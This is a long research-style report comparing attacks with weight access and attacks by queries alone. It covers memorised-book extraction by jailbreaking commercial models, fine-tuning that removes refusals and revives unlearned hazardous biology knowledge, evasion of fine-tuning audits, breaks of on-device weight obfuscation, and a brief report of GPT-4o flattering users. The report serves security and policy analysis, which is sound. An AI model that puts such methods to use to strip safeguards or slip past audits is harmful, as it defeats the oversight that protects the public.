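*ImpMIA* (2025) notes that a 2024 extension covers more realistic fine-tuning, but that such attacks are still limited to a few thousand training examples and mostly simple networks. Haim and colleagues acknowledged that the equations are not guaranteed to have a unique solution, and *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) argues that an attacker needs some prior knowledge of the data to find the right one. For photos, an attacker always has some, such as the range of possible colours.

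This attack can't be run with queries alone, because it needs the weights and the gradients with respect to them. In principle, though, an attacker could copy a small fully connected network from its answers to queries, and then attack the copy. Haim and colleagues attacked networks of this kind.

### Reciting memorised text

An attacker can extract training data from a language model much more directly, by giving it the beginning of a document and asking it to continue. Whether the attacker needs token probabilities depends on whether the goal is to measure memorisation or to obtain the text.

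To measure it, a researcher takes a passage from a known document, gives the model the first half and multiplies together the probabilities of the tokens in the second half:

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

If the second half of the passage has 50 tokens and the model gives each one a 90% probability, the probability of generating all of them, *P*, is 0.5%. Calculating *P* from token probabilities takes one pass through the model and no text generation. With generated text alone, the researcher would need about 580 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the passage at least once. For this measurement, weight access adds only the token probabilities, which many hosted services don't return for text that the user supplies.

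Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. Most of the models they tested had not memorised most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter novel so thoroughly that the researchers could regenerate nearly the whole book from its first few words.

An attacker who doesn't have the document can't calculate *P* for it, and has to make the model produce the text. This works on hosted models too. For *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked four commercial models to continue the opening of a book and then repeatedly asked for more. They measured how much of the first Harry Potter novel came back almost word for word:

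| Model | Jailbreak needed? | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% |

Generated text alone was therefore enough to recover most of a famous book from three of the four services. The settings differed between models, so the table doesn't fairly rank how much each had memorised. GPT-4.1's figure is low partly because the model eventually refused to continue. Weight access could help most with refusals like this, because an attacker can fine-tune the model to stop refusing.

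The two studies tested different models, so they don't show how much more an attacker could recover from one model by having its weights. Their results also don't carry over to private records, because a bestseller probably appears many times in the training data, in whole or in quotations, whereas a patient's letter may appear once.

### What European guidance requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, applies to personal data but not to anonymous data. If attackers can recover people's data from a model, its developer may have to treat the model itself as personal data. In a July 2026 draft, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, applied its general test for anonymity to AI models. The consultation on the draft was open until 30 October, according to Lewis Silkin's *Schrödinger's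 data* (2026).

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) treat a model as data aggregated into correlations, which people may still be able to prompt for conclusions about individuals. The model fails one of the three criteria for anonymity if such a conclusion is about an identifiable person, could affect that person's rights or interests, and depends on the person's own data. A developer can test for this dependence by comparing the model with one trained without that person's records. A face recovered from a recognition model would usually meet this test for dependence, because a model trained without the person would have no score for that person that an attacker could use to search for the face.

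If a model fails a criterion, the developer must then consider whether anyone is reasonably likely to identify people from it, given the cost, time and technology involved. The EDPB counts methods that a recipient could hire someone else to use, and says that data is anonymous as a whole only if the risk is insignificant for every person in it. Recovering a few dozen of 500 training images could therefore be enough for a model to count as personal data.

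The draft doesn't explain how to treat a model's weights as opposed to its answers. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) point out this gap in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, which builds on the consultation reply from their institute, RISE (Research Institutes of Sweden). They ask how to compare the two for a company that can either ship the weights to its customers or offer a query service that returns only labels. They note that, under an earlier EDPB opinion, the conclusion may differ between a public model and an internal one.

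They argue that the weights add little to membership inference, because the best-established attacks use only a model's outputs. They say reconstruction may gain more from the weights, so a developer who tests only for membership inference could miss part of the risk of releasing them. They cite Haim and colleagues as evidence, but the networks in that work were very small. The face-recognition results support the same conclusion with models that recognize thousands of people, although in that case the weights improve an attack that already works through queries.

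The type of access also affects how long a developer can rely on a test. A provider can restrict or withdraw a query service when someone publishes a better attack, but nobody can recall weights that others have copied. The EDPB says that anonymous data becomes personal again if the risk of identification is no longer insignificant. Brännvall and colleagues therefore suggest testing weights before release against a stronger attacker than the developer expects, or training with differential privacy, whose guarantee doesn't depend on the attack.

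The draft doesn't mention sealed on-device models, which fall between these cases, but its general rules suggest how regulators might approach them. Security controls can count in a developer's favour, but a developer relying on encryption must consider whether someone holding the data could break it. A licence term banning reverse engineering would count for less, because the EDPB doesn't treat a contractual ban as equivalent to a legal one and accepts it only as a supplement to technical protection.

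## What weights allow that queries do not

Every attack described so far leaves the target model unchanged. An attacker who has the weights can also modify them, alter the model's internal activations while it runs, omit a provider's filters, and keep the copy indefinitely. Sending more queries to the original model achieves none of this, so researchers cannot express this advantage as a number of queries. They can still compare what each kind of attacker ultimately gets out of a model.

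Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors who can only query a model will miss some of its failures. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so a failure that appears only after one unusual phrase is easy to overlook. When a system refuses a request, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the answer. Queries can prove that a failure exists, but not that there are none.

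They also argued that gradients produce stronger attacks, but conceded that some black-box methods are competitive against language models. Later tests of prompt attacks give little support to the claim about gradients. Their point about fine-tuning is better supported. A developer may have suppressed an ability without removing it, and a little more training can bring it back even if no known prompt does.

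### Changing activations and weights

A language model passes a list of numbers, the hidden state *h*, from each layer to the next. In an activation attack, the attacker adds a small list of numbers δ at one layer and lets the rest of the network continue from the result:

*h*′ = *h* + δ

The attacker can use gradients to choose δ. They are more reliable here than for prompts, because the numbers in δ can take any value, while a prompt has to be made of discrete tokens. The backward pass also stops at the chosen layer instead of continuing to the prompt, which saves computing time. The change lasts for one run and leaves the weights as they were. An attacker who can only send text can't do this, because there may be no prompt that produces *h*′.

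Fine-tuning changes the model permanently. Each step moves the weights θ a small distance η in the direction that lowers the loss on the new examples:

θ ← θ − η · ∇*L*(θ)

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs fewer computing resources. It freezes the original weights and, for each large matrix, trains two narrow matrices and adds their product to the original. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, while two narrow matrices of width 16 have 131,072 in total, less than 1% as many.

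### Tampering compared with attacks on the input

The most direct comparison comes from Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They trained Meta's Llama 3 8B with eight unlearning methods, each meant to remove knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon. They then tried to recover that knowledge with five attacks on the input, including GCG and PAIR, and six tampering attacks, which change activations or weights.

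The table gives accuracy on a multiple-choice test where guessing scores about 25%. The last column rates how well the model could still hold a conversation before any attack:

| Unlearning method | Before attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation score (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
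| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 7.8 |

Input attacks raised the unlearned models' accuracy by 1 to 14 points. Tampering raised it by 31 to 47 points on every model except the one trained with TAR. TAR is designed to resist tampering, but it left the model barely able to converse.

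The fine-tuning attacks also needed little compute and data. None used more than 16 steps or 128 examples, and a single step recovered more than 25 points on six of the eight methods. Che and colleagues tested 65 versions of the model, most of them saved at different stages of unlearning. The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best input attack on 64 versions. It also matched or beat a private input attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, on 60.

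Tampering seems to have mostly revived knowledge that unlearning had suppressed. Some of the fine-tuning examples were biology papers, which could have taught the model new facts, but tampering raised the original model's accuracy by only 1 point. On the original model, the best input attack did slightly better than tampering, so the advantage of changing the weights seems to depend on how much knowledge the developer has suppressed.

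The comparison probably understates the strength of input attacks somewhat, because each attack had to work on every question, while a real attacker could tailor a prompt to a single question. It also covers only one small model. Che and colleagues found a similar pattern in nine other versions of that model, most of them trained by their developers to refuse harmful requests.

Developers have tried to make such training harder to undo. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that developers often claim their defences resist thousands of fine-tuning examples or more. When other teams tested these defences, the best held for only several hundred steps. Even a defence that lasted for thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes and tens of dollars to break.

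### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Recovering suppressed knowledge is most dangerous when the model knows a lot. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, before OpenAI released its weights. They simulated an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but lacked the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

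Training the model to stop refusing cut its refusal rate on harmful requests to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. After further training in biology and in cybersecurity, its biology scores rose substantially, partly because it no longer refused. On one set of written questions, the released model scored zero because it declined to answer, while the altered model beat the estimated score of human experts.

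Cybersecurity scores barely changed. The original model had never refused those tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. No version could complete the simulated network attacks without hints.

Wallace and colleagues also compared the altered model with o3, a stronger model that OpenAI offered only as a hosted service. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent the most an attacker could get by jailbreaking it. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the two were about level. In biology, then, complete control over the weaker model helped an attacker at most about as much as a perfect jailbreak of the stronger one. But real jailbreaks are seldom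 perfect, and a provider can ban people who attempt them, so the weights may give a larger advantage in practice than this comparison suggests.

Other open-weight models already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests, and Wallace and colleagues judged that releasing it added little risk. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded that even the altered model fell short of its "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

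OpenAI was judging its own product, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a better-equipped attacker might have drawn more capability from the model. But they didn't fine-tune the rival open models, which makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. They also warn that a series of releases could together push open models past the threshold, even if each adds little risk. Their finding therefore applies only to one model in August 2025.

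### No filters and no recall

An attacker who queries a hosted model often has to get past the provider's filters as well as the model's own refusals. Someone with the weights can run the model without the filters, which requires no gradient computation or training.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, lists steps the provider of a hosted model can take after launch: update the filters, cut off users, monitor use, or shut the model down. None of these works on a copy that someone else holds. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't have done the same with downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, according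 to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues.

OpenAI will remove o3 from its developer service on 11 December 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page, but every downloaded copy of gpt-oss, including altered ones, will still run.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can't recall them afterward. A fix for an open model reaches only the people who choose to install it.

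### Fine-tuning services narrow the gap

Some providers let customers fine-tune hosted models, so changing the weights doesn't always require having them. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, the customer uploads examples, OpenAI updates the weights, and the customer gets a name for querying the new model.

Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) argued that fine-tuning services bring the risk of closed models close to that of open ones. It drew on experiments that fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Meta's Llama 2 directly. Ten harmful examples were enough to make either model answer most harmful requests, and the OpenAI job cost less than $0.20. The models also complied with kinds of request absent from the examples, which suggests that the training removed a general restraint rather than teaching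 new skills.

A hosted fine-tuning service gives the customer much less than the weights would. The fine-tuned model stays on the provider's servers, and Microsoft says customers of its hosted service can't download the models they fine-tune. Customers also can't change activations during a run or switch off the provider's monitoring.

The provider can also inspect each fine-tuning job. Microsoft screens the training data, stops a job if it finds harmful content above a set severity, and tests the finished model before the customer can use it. OpenAI also tests all fine-tuned models, according to its *Safety checks* page.

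This inspection catches only some attacks. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested a language model as an auditor that could examine the training data and question both the original and fine-tuned models. The auditor detected 56.2% of harmful jobs and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. If 20 of 10,000 jobs were harmful, it would catch about 11 of them and raise about 100 false alarms. The test used jobs that basic screening of the data had missed, so cruder attacks might be easier to catch. The false-alarm rate is uncertain because the test included only five harmless models, each audited 20 times.

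A provider can also end the service. OpenAI closed fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs after 6 January 2027. It scheduled fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the hosted model in the Stanford experiment, to shut down on 23 October 2026. Anyone who fine-tuned Llama 2 in the same way can still run the modified model.

### How much there is to release

An attacker may gain little by removing refusals from a small on-device model. A skin-cancer classifier has no refusals to remove, and a language model with 2 to 4 billion parameters knows far less than gpt-oss-120b. People who want a small unrestricted language model can also get one without attacking a phone. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues report that developers have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. A model copied from a device adds to the risk only if it can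 do something harmful that those models can't.

Small models are also easier to alter. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power. That barrier hardly exists for a model that runs on a phone. Serious harm does not always require a frontier model either. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Wallace and colleagues add that even small open models could reach OpenAI's High threshold if progress continues at a similar pace.

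### Using an altered copy or fooling someone else's

All these advantages go to an attacker who wants to use the altered model. An attacker who wants to fool the original model on another person's device gains much less. For example, a forger who wants a shop's banknote reader to accept fake notes can retrain their own copy of the model to accept anything. But the shop's reader still runs the original weights, so the forger needs a note that fools the original model.

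Tampering can help with that search indirectly, because an attacker could use it to decide which models are worth attacking. Che and colleagues found that models vulnerable to several kinds of tampering also tended to be vulnerable to input attacks. They used the results of some attacks to predict a model's worst result under input attacks. Adding tampering results raised the correlation between prediction and outcome from 0.77 to 0.83.

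Tampering can reveal a weakness without providing an input that exploits it. On the model that used representation rerouting for unlearning, tampering raised accuracy from 26% to 66%, which showed that much of the knowledge was still there, but the best of the five input attacks reached only 28%.

Altered weights would affect a victim directly only if they reached the victim's device. Open-weight models often pass through several developers before reaching users, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues warn that any of these developers could insert a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears. To change a victim's copy of a model inside a phone app, an attacker would have to replace the file on the victim's phone or persuade the victim to install a doctored app. Reading the weights on their own phone doesn't let the attacker do either.

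## Hiding the weights on the device

A maker can keep a model's weights from the device's owner by running the whole model in a trusted execution environment (TEE). The owner can then query the model without limit but can't compute its gradients. This is slow because the protected area can't use the graphics processor (GPU) that normally runs neural networks. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) measured the slowdown on a desktop computer with SGX, Intel's protected hardware. ResNet-18 classified 289 images a second on the GPU and fewer than 8 in the protected area, while VGG-16 fell from 103 to 1.6. Both protected speeds are well below the 30 or so images a second that real-time services need.

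Designers therefore split the model. In a TEE-shielded partition, the protected hardware runs the parts the designer considers sensitive, and the exposed GPU runs the rest. The attacker can read everything on the GPU, but the designer hopes this reveals no more than queries would. The schemes also return only labels and keep the confidence scores inside the protected hardware. Zhang and colleagues checked 24 popular Android apps, and all of them showed users only a label.

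### Five ways to split a model

Zhang and colleagues attacked five schemes published between 2020 and 2023. They assumed that the developer had fine-tuned a public model, which the attacker could identify and download. The attack has three phases:

1. Start from the public model and overwrite its weights with those exposed on the GPU. The shielded parts keep their public values.
2. Query the target for labels and train the starting model on them.
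3. Run membership inference on the finished copy, using a classifier that judges each record by the copy's confidence scores.

If nothing is shielded, the attacker already has the model and can skip the first two phases. If everything is shielded, the attacker has only the public model and the labels.

Zhang and colleagues ran the attack on three architectures and four image collections, for 12 tests in total. They measured stealing by the share of new images that the copy labelled correctly, and membership inference by the share of correct guesses. The table divides each result by the result with everything shielded, then averages over the 12 tests:

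| Scheme | What the protected hardware holds | Stealing | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 4.28 | 1.39 |
| DarkneTZ | The last layer | 3.92 | 1.28 |
| Serdab | The first four layers | 4.03 | 1.34 |
| Magnitude | The largest 1% of weights, and the ReLU steps | 3.91 | 1.25 |
| SOTER | A random 20% of layers | 3.76 | 1.16 |
| ShadowNet | The ReLU steps; the other layers run on the GPU in disguise | 4.28 | 1.39 |
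| Full shielding | Everything | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In model stealing, all five schemes left the attacker much closer to having the whole model than to having only labels. In membership inference, SOTER removed more than half of the attacker's advantage, and the other four schemes removed less than half. ShadowNet gave no measurable protection on average. It adds random masks to a layer's filters and shuffles their order, but it reuses each mask. Subtracting one filter from another that shares its mask cancels the mask, and the attacker can recognise such pairs because their difference varies far less than the masks do. Zhang and colleagues then compared the unmasked filters with those of the public model and recovered more than 95% of the original positions.

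### What the ratios measure

The 4.28 for stealing corresponds to an average accuracy of 84% with the full weights and 24% with labels alone. But the attacker could query the target on only a small number of images, less than 1% of the size of its training set. For CIFAR-10, that is fewer than 500 labels, which would cost about $1.20 at the $2.40 per thousand used in earlier examples. A fully shielded ResNet-18 running at the measured speed would produce that many labels in about a minute, and would label all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images in under two hours.

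The ratio therefore compares an attacker who has the weights with one who stops after a minute of queries. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the accuracies were 95.9% and 19.9%, a ratio of 4.8. If more queries raised the second figure to 80%, the ratio would fall to 1.2. Zhang and colleagues ran tests with up to 30,000 queries, but only to compare their own defence with full shielding, so they give no ratio for exposed weights with more queries.

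The number of classes affects the ratio too. On a face dataset with four classes, where even a poor copy gets many images right, the ratio was about 2. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it was between 5.3 and 6.7. Because the tasks differ this much, an average across them is a poor guide to the ratio for any particular model.

The membership figures have a different problem, which is that their ratio of 1.39 compares an attack that uses confidence scores with one that does no better than chance. An attacker with the full weights used the target's confidence scores and guessed membership correctly 69.6% of the time on average. With everything shielded, the attacker used a copy made from the public model and a few labels. This copy contained almost no information about the target's training data, so the attacker guessed correctly 50% of the time.

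An attacker who sees only labels can still do better than that, for example by counting every correctly labelled record as a member. The target models labelled nearly all their training images correctly but only 48% to 93% of new ones. At those accuracies, this rule would be right about 61% of the time on average, which cuts the ratio from 1.39 to 1.14.

Most of the remaining advantage comes from seeing the model's scores. Zhang and colleagues also tried an attack that used the target's gradients, which raised average accuracy from 69.6% to 71.1%. It did better in 9 of the 12 tests but much worse in one, where accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. A sealed model that returned scores would therefore have revealed most of what an attacker could learn from the weights with this method.

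The copies also worked as surrogates for crafting adversarial examples. Zhang and colleagues ran seven steps of PGD on each copy, limiting changes to 3% of the colour range, and tried the results on the target. Across 20 tests, which included two more architectures, attacks using the full weights succeeded at least 98.8% of the time. Shielding the last layer with DarkneTZ left the success rate at 95% or more. Copies made with everything shielded succeeded only 4% to 27% of the time, but an attacker could use a label-only attack instead. Such attacks can fool an undefended ImageNet classifier in fewer than 1,000 queries, which a fully shielded ResNet-18 would answer in just over two minutes.

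### Keeping the private part small

One remedy is to shield more of the model. Zhang and colleagues increased the shielded share until attacks did no better than with full shielding. When they worked backwards from the last layer, stopping membership inference required shielding 16.5% of the model's computation on average, but stopping model stealing required 82%. When they started elsewhere, stopping stealing required more than 90%. The necessary share varied so much between models and data sets that a developer would have to test each case.

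According to the TEESlice paper, earlier schemes leak because developers train the whole model on private data before deciding what to hide, and by then every layer holds some private information. TEESlice leaves a public model unchanged and trains small extra pieces that connect its layers. Only these pieces and the public model's nonlinear steps run in the protected hardware, so the GPU holds only weights that anyone could have downloaded. The shielded part averaged about 5% of the computation, and the model processed 41 to 86 images a second with almost no loss of accuracy. Membership inference did no better than chance, and the stealing ratio fell to 1.23.

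The data that passes between the protected hardware and the GPU could still reveal the private pieces. The protected hardware therefore adds random numbers *r* to each input *h* before sending it out, then removes their effect from the answer:

(*h* + *r*)*W* − *rW* = *hW*

Here *W* is the layer's weight matrix. Calculating *rW* takes as much work as calculating *hW*, so the protected hardware saves time only if someone has prepared *rW* in advance. Each mask is safe for only one use, and reviewers of the paper worried that a heavily used device would run out. Zhang and colleagues replied that the maker could send more.

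### Obfuscated language models

Some designers avoid that supply problem by storing a small fixed set of masks on the device and mixing them in new proportions each time. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) shows that this destroys the protection. If the device stores ten masks, every mixture lies in the same ten-dimensional space, even though each mask may contain thousands of numbers. An attacker who records enough traffic to the GPU can work out that space and separate the noise from the data.

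This attack has been used against TransLinkGuard, which puts a language model's weights on the GPU in a secret shuffled order. Once the attacker has removed the noise, they can work out the order from the data without a public model for comparison. Recovering one layer's secrets from Meta's LLaMA-3 8B took about six minutes, and the method also worked at the scale of a 405-billion-parameter model.

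A 2025 scheme called ArrowCloak disguises the weights more thoroughly. It treats each column *w*ᵢ of a weight matrix as an arrow, changes its length, turns it by adding a multiple of a secret vector *v*, and then shuffles the columns. Before shuffling, the exposed column is:

*p*ᵢ*w*ᵢ + *q*ᵢ*v*

where *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are secret numbers that differ between columns. Without the added vector, an attacker could match columns to the public model by direction, since fine-tuning usually turns them only slightly.

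The scheme is weak because it adds a multiple of the same *v* to every column in a matrix. Suppose a private column is (1, 2, 2), *v* is (0, 0, 1), *p* is 3 and *q* is 5. The exposed column is (3, 6, 11), which points in a noticeably different direction from the private one. But if the attacker knows that *v* affects only the third number, they can ignore that number and compare (3, 6) with the first two numbers of each public column. A public column of (1.1, 2, 1.9) then matches almost perfectly.

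*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents a working attack based on this. Adding a large multiple of *v* to every column makes *v* the strongest direction in the exposed matrix, so a singular value decomposition finds it. The attacker removes that direction from both models, matches their columns, and solves for *p* and *q*. The attack needs no queries. In six tests it matched at least 99.92% of the columns. The rebuilt classifiers agreed with the originals on 94.4% to 99.5% of inputs, and their accuracy differed by at most 1.59 percentage points.

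ArrowCloak's designers had argued that recovering the weights was as hard as learning with errors, a problem on which much modern cryptography depends. Liu and colleagues found that the argument ran in the wrong direction. The designers had rewritten their scheme to look like learning with errors, when they needed to show that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve that problem.

Using more secret vectors protects the model better. A rebuilt sentiment classifier agreed with the original on 95.5% of inputs with 64 vectors, but on only 48.1% with 512, about what guessing would give on a task with two labels. However, the protected hardware then has to store and correct for 512 directions, which gives up some of the speed the scheme was meant to provide. The attack still matched 99.98% of the columns.

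Most other disguises share a similar weakness. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed that the weight transformations in seven published schemes are all special cases of one formula:

exposed weights = (*W* + *S* + *L*) · *D* · Π

*S* changes a small share of the entries, *L* adds multiples of a few secret vectors, *D* rescales the columns, and Π shuffles them. None of these steps mixes one column with another, so each column keeps much of its direction. Many schemes change *L*, *D* and Π regularly to stop an attacker from studying one fixed disguise. The Collapse attack uses these changes by comparing several disguised versions of the same weights to undo the relative shuffling and remove *L*. It then matches the columns to the public model and repairs the remaining errors by training on a small set of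 labelled examples.

Zhou and colleagues tested Collapse on five of the schemes and on the full formula, using models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. On average the copies were 90% to 91% accurate, compared with 91.1% for an attacker who had the real weights and 62.5% for one who had only the public model and the same small set of examples. The ratio between the last two figures is 1.46, far below the 4.28 for image classifiers. Accuracy with full weights was similar in both cases, so most of the difference comes from the weaker attacker's higher accuracy here. All the tests used classification tasks, so they don't show how well a copy would write text.

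They also propose a stronger disguise that mixes columns and rows. It reduced the average accuracy of the copies to 62.2%, the same as for copies made without access to the disguised weights, and ran about as fast as ArrowCloak. But they tested it only against the existing version of Collapse. ArrowCloak also withstood the best attack known when it appeared, but was broken about a year later.

Collapse and the attack on ArrowCloak both rely on the public model that the protected model was derived from. Training a model from scratch would prevent both attacks, but many app developers can't afford to do that. Training from scratch also wouldn't stop the attack on recycled masks.

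### Reading weights from power use

All of these studies assume that attackers can't see into the protected hardware. An attacker who owns the device can also measure its processor's power use, which depends slightly on the numbers being processed. A recording of the power used while the model runs on one input is called a trace.

A neuron multiplies each input *x*ᵢ by a weight *w*ᵢ and adds the result to a running sum:

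*z*ᵢ₊₁ = *z*ᵢ + *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

The processor stores each sum as a string of bits, and replacing one sum with the next uses more power if more bits flip. To find *w*ᵢ, the attacker tries every plausible value, predicts the number of flips for each input, and keeps the value whose predictions correlate best with the traces. The attacker then moves on to the next weight, and eventually the next layer.

*ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, published in November 2026, tested this method on complete, trained models. The researchers simulated the traces, at first without measurement noise, which gave the attacker better information than any real instrument could. Under those conditions, an attacker can recover the key of AES, a standard cipher, from fewer than ten traces. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with eight layers and about 550,000 weights, the attack still got some weights wrong after 150,000 traces.

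Rounding to 16-bit numbers, which also hinders copying through queries, causes many of the errors. If the running sum is near 10 and two candidate weights give products that differ by 0.001, adding either product usually gives the same rounded sum. The predicted power use is then the same for both candidates, so the attacker can't tell them apart.

The same rounding makes such errors fairly harmless, because a slightly wrong weight often leaves the model's sums unchanged. If power use reflects the number of flipped bits, 5,000 noise-free traces gave a copy as accurate as the original. If it reflects the number of ones in the stored sum, which gives the attacker less information, the copy took 20,000 traces. PGD attacks prepared on these copies fooled the original about as often as attacks prepared with the real weights, and more often than attacks from a surrogate trained on CIFAR-10. An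 attacker who wants gradients therefore doesn't need an exact copy if the weight errors are small.

Larger models were much harder to copy. A network with 11 layers took 20,000 traces even in the more favourable case. For ResNet-18, which has 21 layers, 200,000 traces were not enough, and analysing them would cost more than $5,000 in computing time. An attacker who recovers only the early layers can still train the rest and get a better surrogate than by training from scratch.

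Noise increases the number of traces needed far more than model size does. On the eight-layer model, random errors with a standard deviation of 4 bits raised that number to about 200,000. At 8 bits it was about 400,000, and at 16 bits 800,000 traces were too few. The researchers estimated from an earlier attack on a real processor that the noise in practice is equivalent to about 850 bits. At that level, 12.24 million traces recovered only 33.9% of the weights in the first layer of EfficientNet-B0, a common image classifier, and 1.7% in the second. Collecting that many traces at 20 a second would take a week.

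The earlier attack looked more successful partly because its target had random weights, and because the attack received the correct values of all previous weights at each step. The researchers know of no attack that has extracted every layer of a realistic trained model from a device, and they doubt that better instruments alone would make one possible. They didn't test models that calculate with whole numbers, which avoid the rounding problem and may have weights that are easier to extract. Many phone apps store their models' weights as whole numbers, so those models may be less safe from power analysis than these results suggest.

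## What queries cost when the provider is watching

An attacker who extracts a model's weights does that work once and can then test attacks in private. An attacker who relies on queries must send more of them for every new target, and the provider sees them all if it hosts the model. Getting caught can hurt the attacker far more than the query fees, which are usually low at current prices.

### Prices per query

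In July 2026, AWS's image-recognition service, *Amazon Rekognition*, cost $1 per thousand images for the first million each month and 80 cents per thousand after that. *Amazon Textract*, which reads text from scanned pages, cost $1.50 per thousand pages. Google Cloud's *Vision API Product Search pricing* lists $4.50 per thousand predictions after a free first thousand, and Oracle charged 25 cents per thousand images in 2025. The $2.40 used in earlier examples falls within this range.

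The table applies three of these prices to attacks from earlier sections, ignoring free allowances and volume discounts. The last column gives the time on a phone that answers 20 queries a second:

| Attack | Queries | At $0.25 per 1,000 | At $1 per 1,000 | At $4.50 per 1,000 | Time on a phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack on ResNet-50, any wrong label | 73 | 2 cents | 7 cents | 33 cents | 4 seconds |
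| NES on Inception v3, chosen label | 11,550 | $2.89 | $11.55 | $52 | 10 minutes |
| Exact copy of a small digit classifier, from scores | 3 million | $750 | $3,000 | $13,500 | 42 hours |
| LeNet-5's convolutional layers, from labels | 2.1 billion | $525,000 | $2.1 million | $9.5 million | 3.3 years |

These prices would deter very few people from fooling an undefended classifier. They are a real obstacle to copying a network from its output labels, although a phone's speed is also an obstacle.

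Commercial services can take more effort to fool than laboratory models. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that attacks on cloud services fall short of the 95% success in under 1,000 queries that some papers claim, and attributes the gap to mistakes in how researchers measured efficiency. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) write in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that one difficulty is that a real service accepts ordinary image files, in which each colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255, while many laboratory attacks rely on changes much smaller than one level. Their attack needed visible changes of 32 levels on a commercial detector of sexual images, compared with 8 levels on laboratory models.

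### The price of a flagged query

Many classifiers exist to catch forbidden material, and someone trying to get past one keeps submitting that material. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore charge the attacker a small base cost for every query and a much larger one for every query that the classifier flags. With the cost of lost accounts written out and engineering added, the total is:

total cost = *Q* · *p* + (*F* / *k*) · *a* + *E*

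Here *Q* is the number of queries and *p* is the price of each. *F* is the number of flagged queries, *k* is the number of flags it takes to lose an account, and *a* is the cost of a new account. *E* is the work of building the attack, which the attacker does once regardless of how many inputs they attack.

Debenedetti and colleagues use Facebook's published rules and similar limits on Twitter to estimate that *k* is between 1,000 and 10,000, meaning that one flagged query is as bad for an attacker as that many unflagged ones. On Facebook, seven violations brought a one-day posting ban and ten brought a 30-day ban, while a user could upload 1,000 harmless photos to a single album.

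Debenedetti and colleagues' attack on a commercial detector shows that accounts can cost an attacker far more than queries. RayS, a label-only attack, took 225 queries, 172 of which were flagged. At $1 per thousand, the queries cost 23 cents. If each account lasts for seven flagged queries, the attacker also needs 25 accounts, which cost $750 at an assumed $30 each. Their stealthier version of RayS took 311 queries, but only 79 were flagged, so the queries cost 31 cents and the 12 accounts cost $360.

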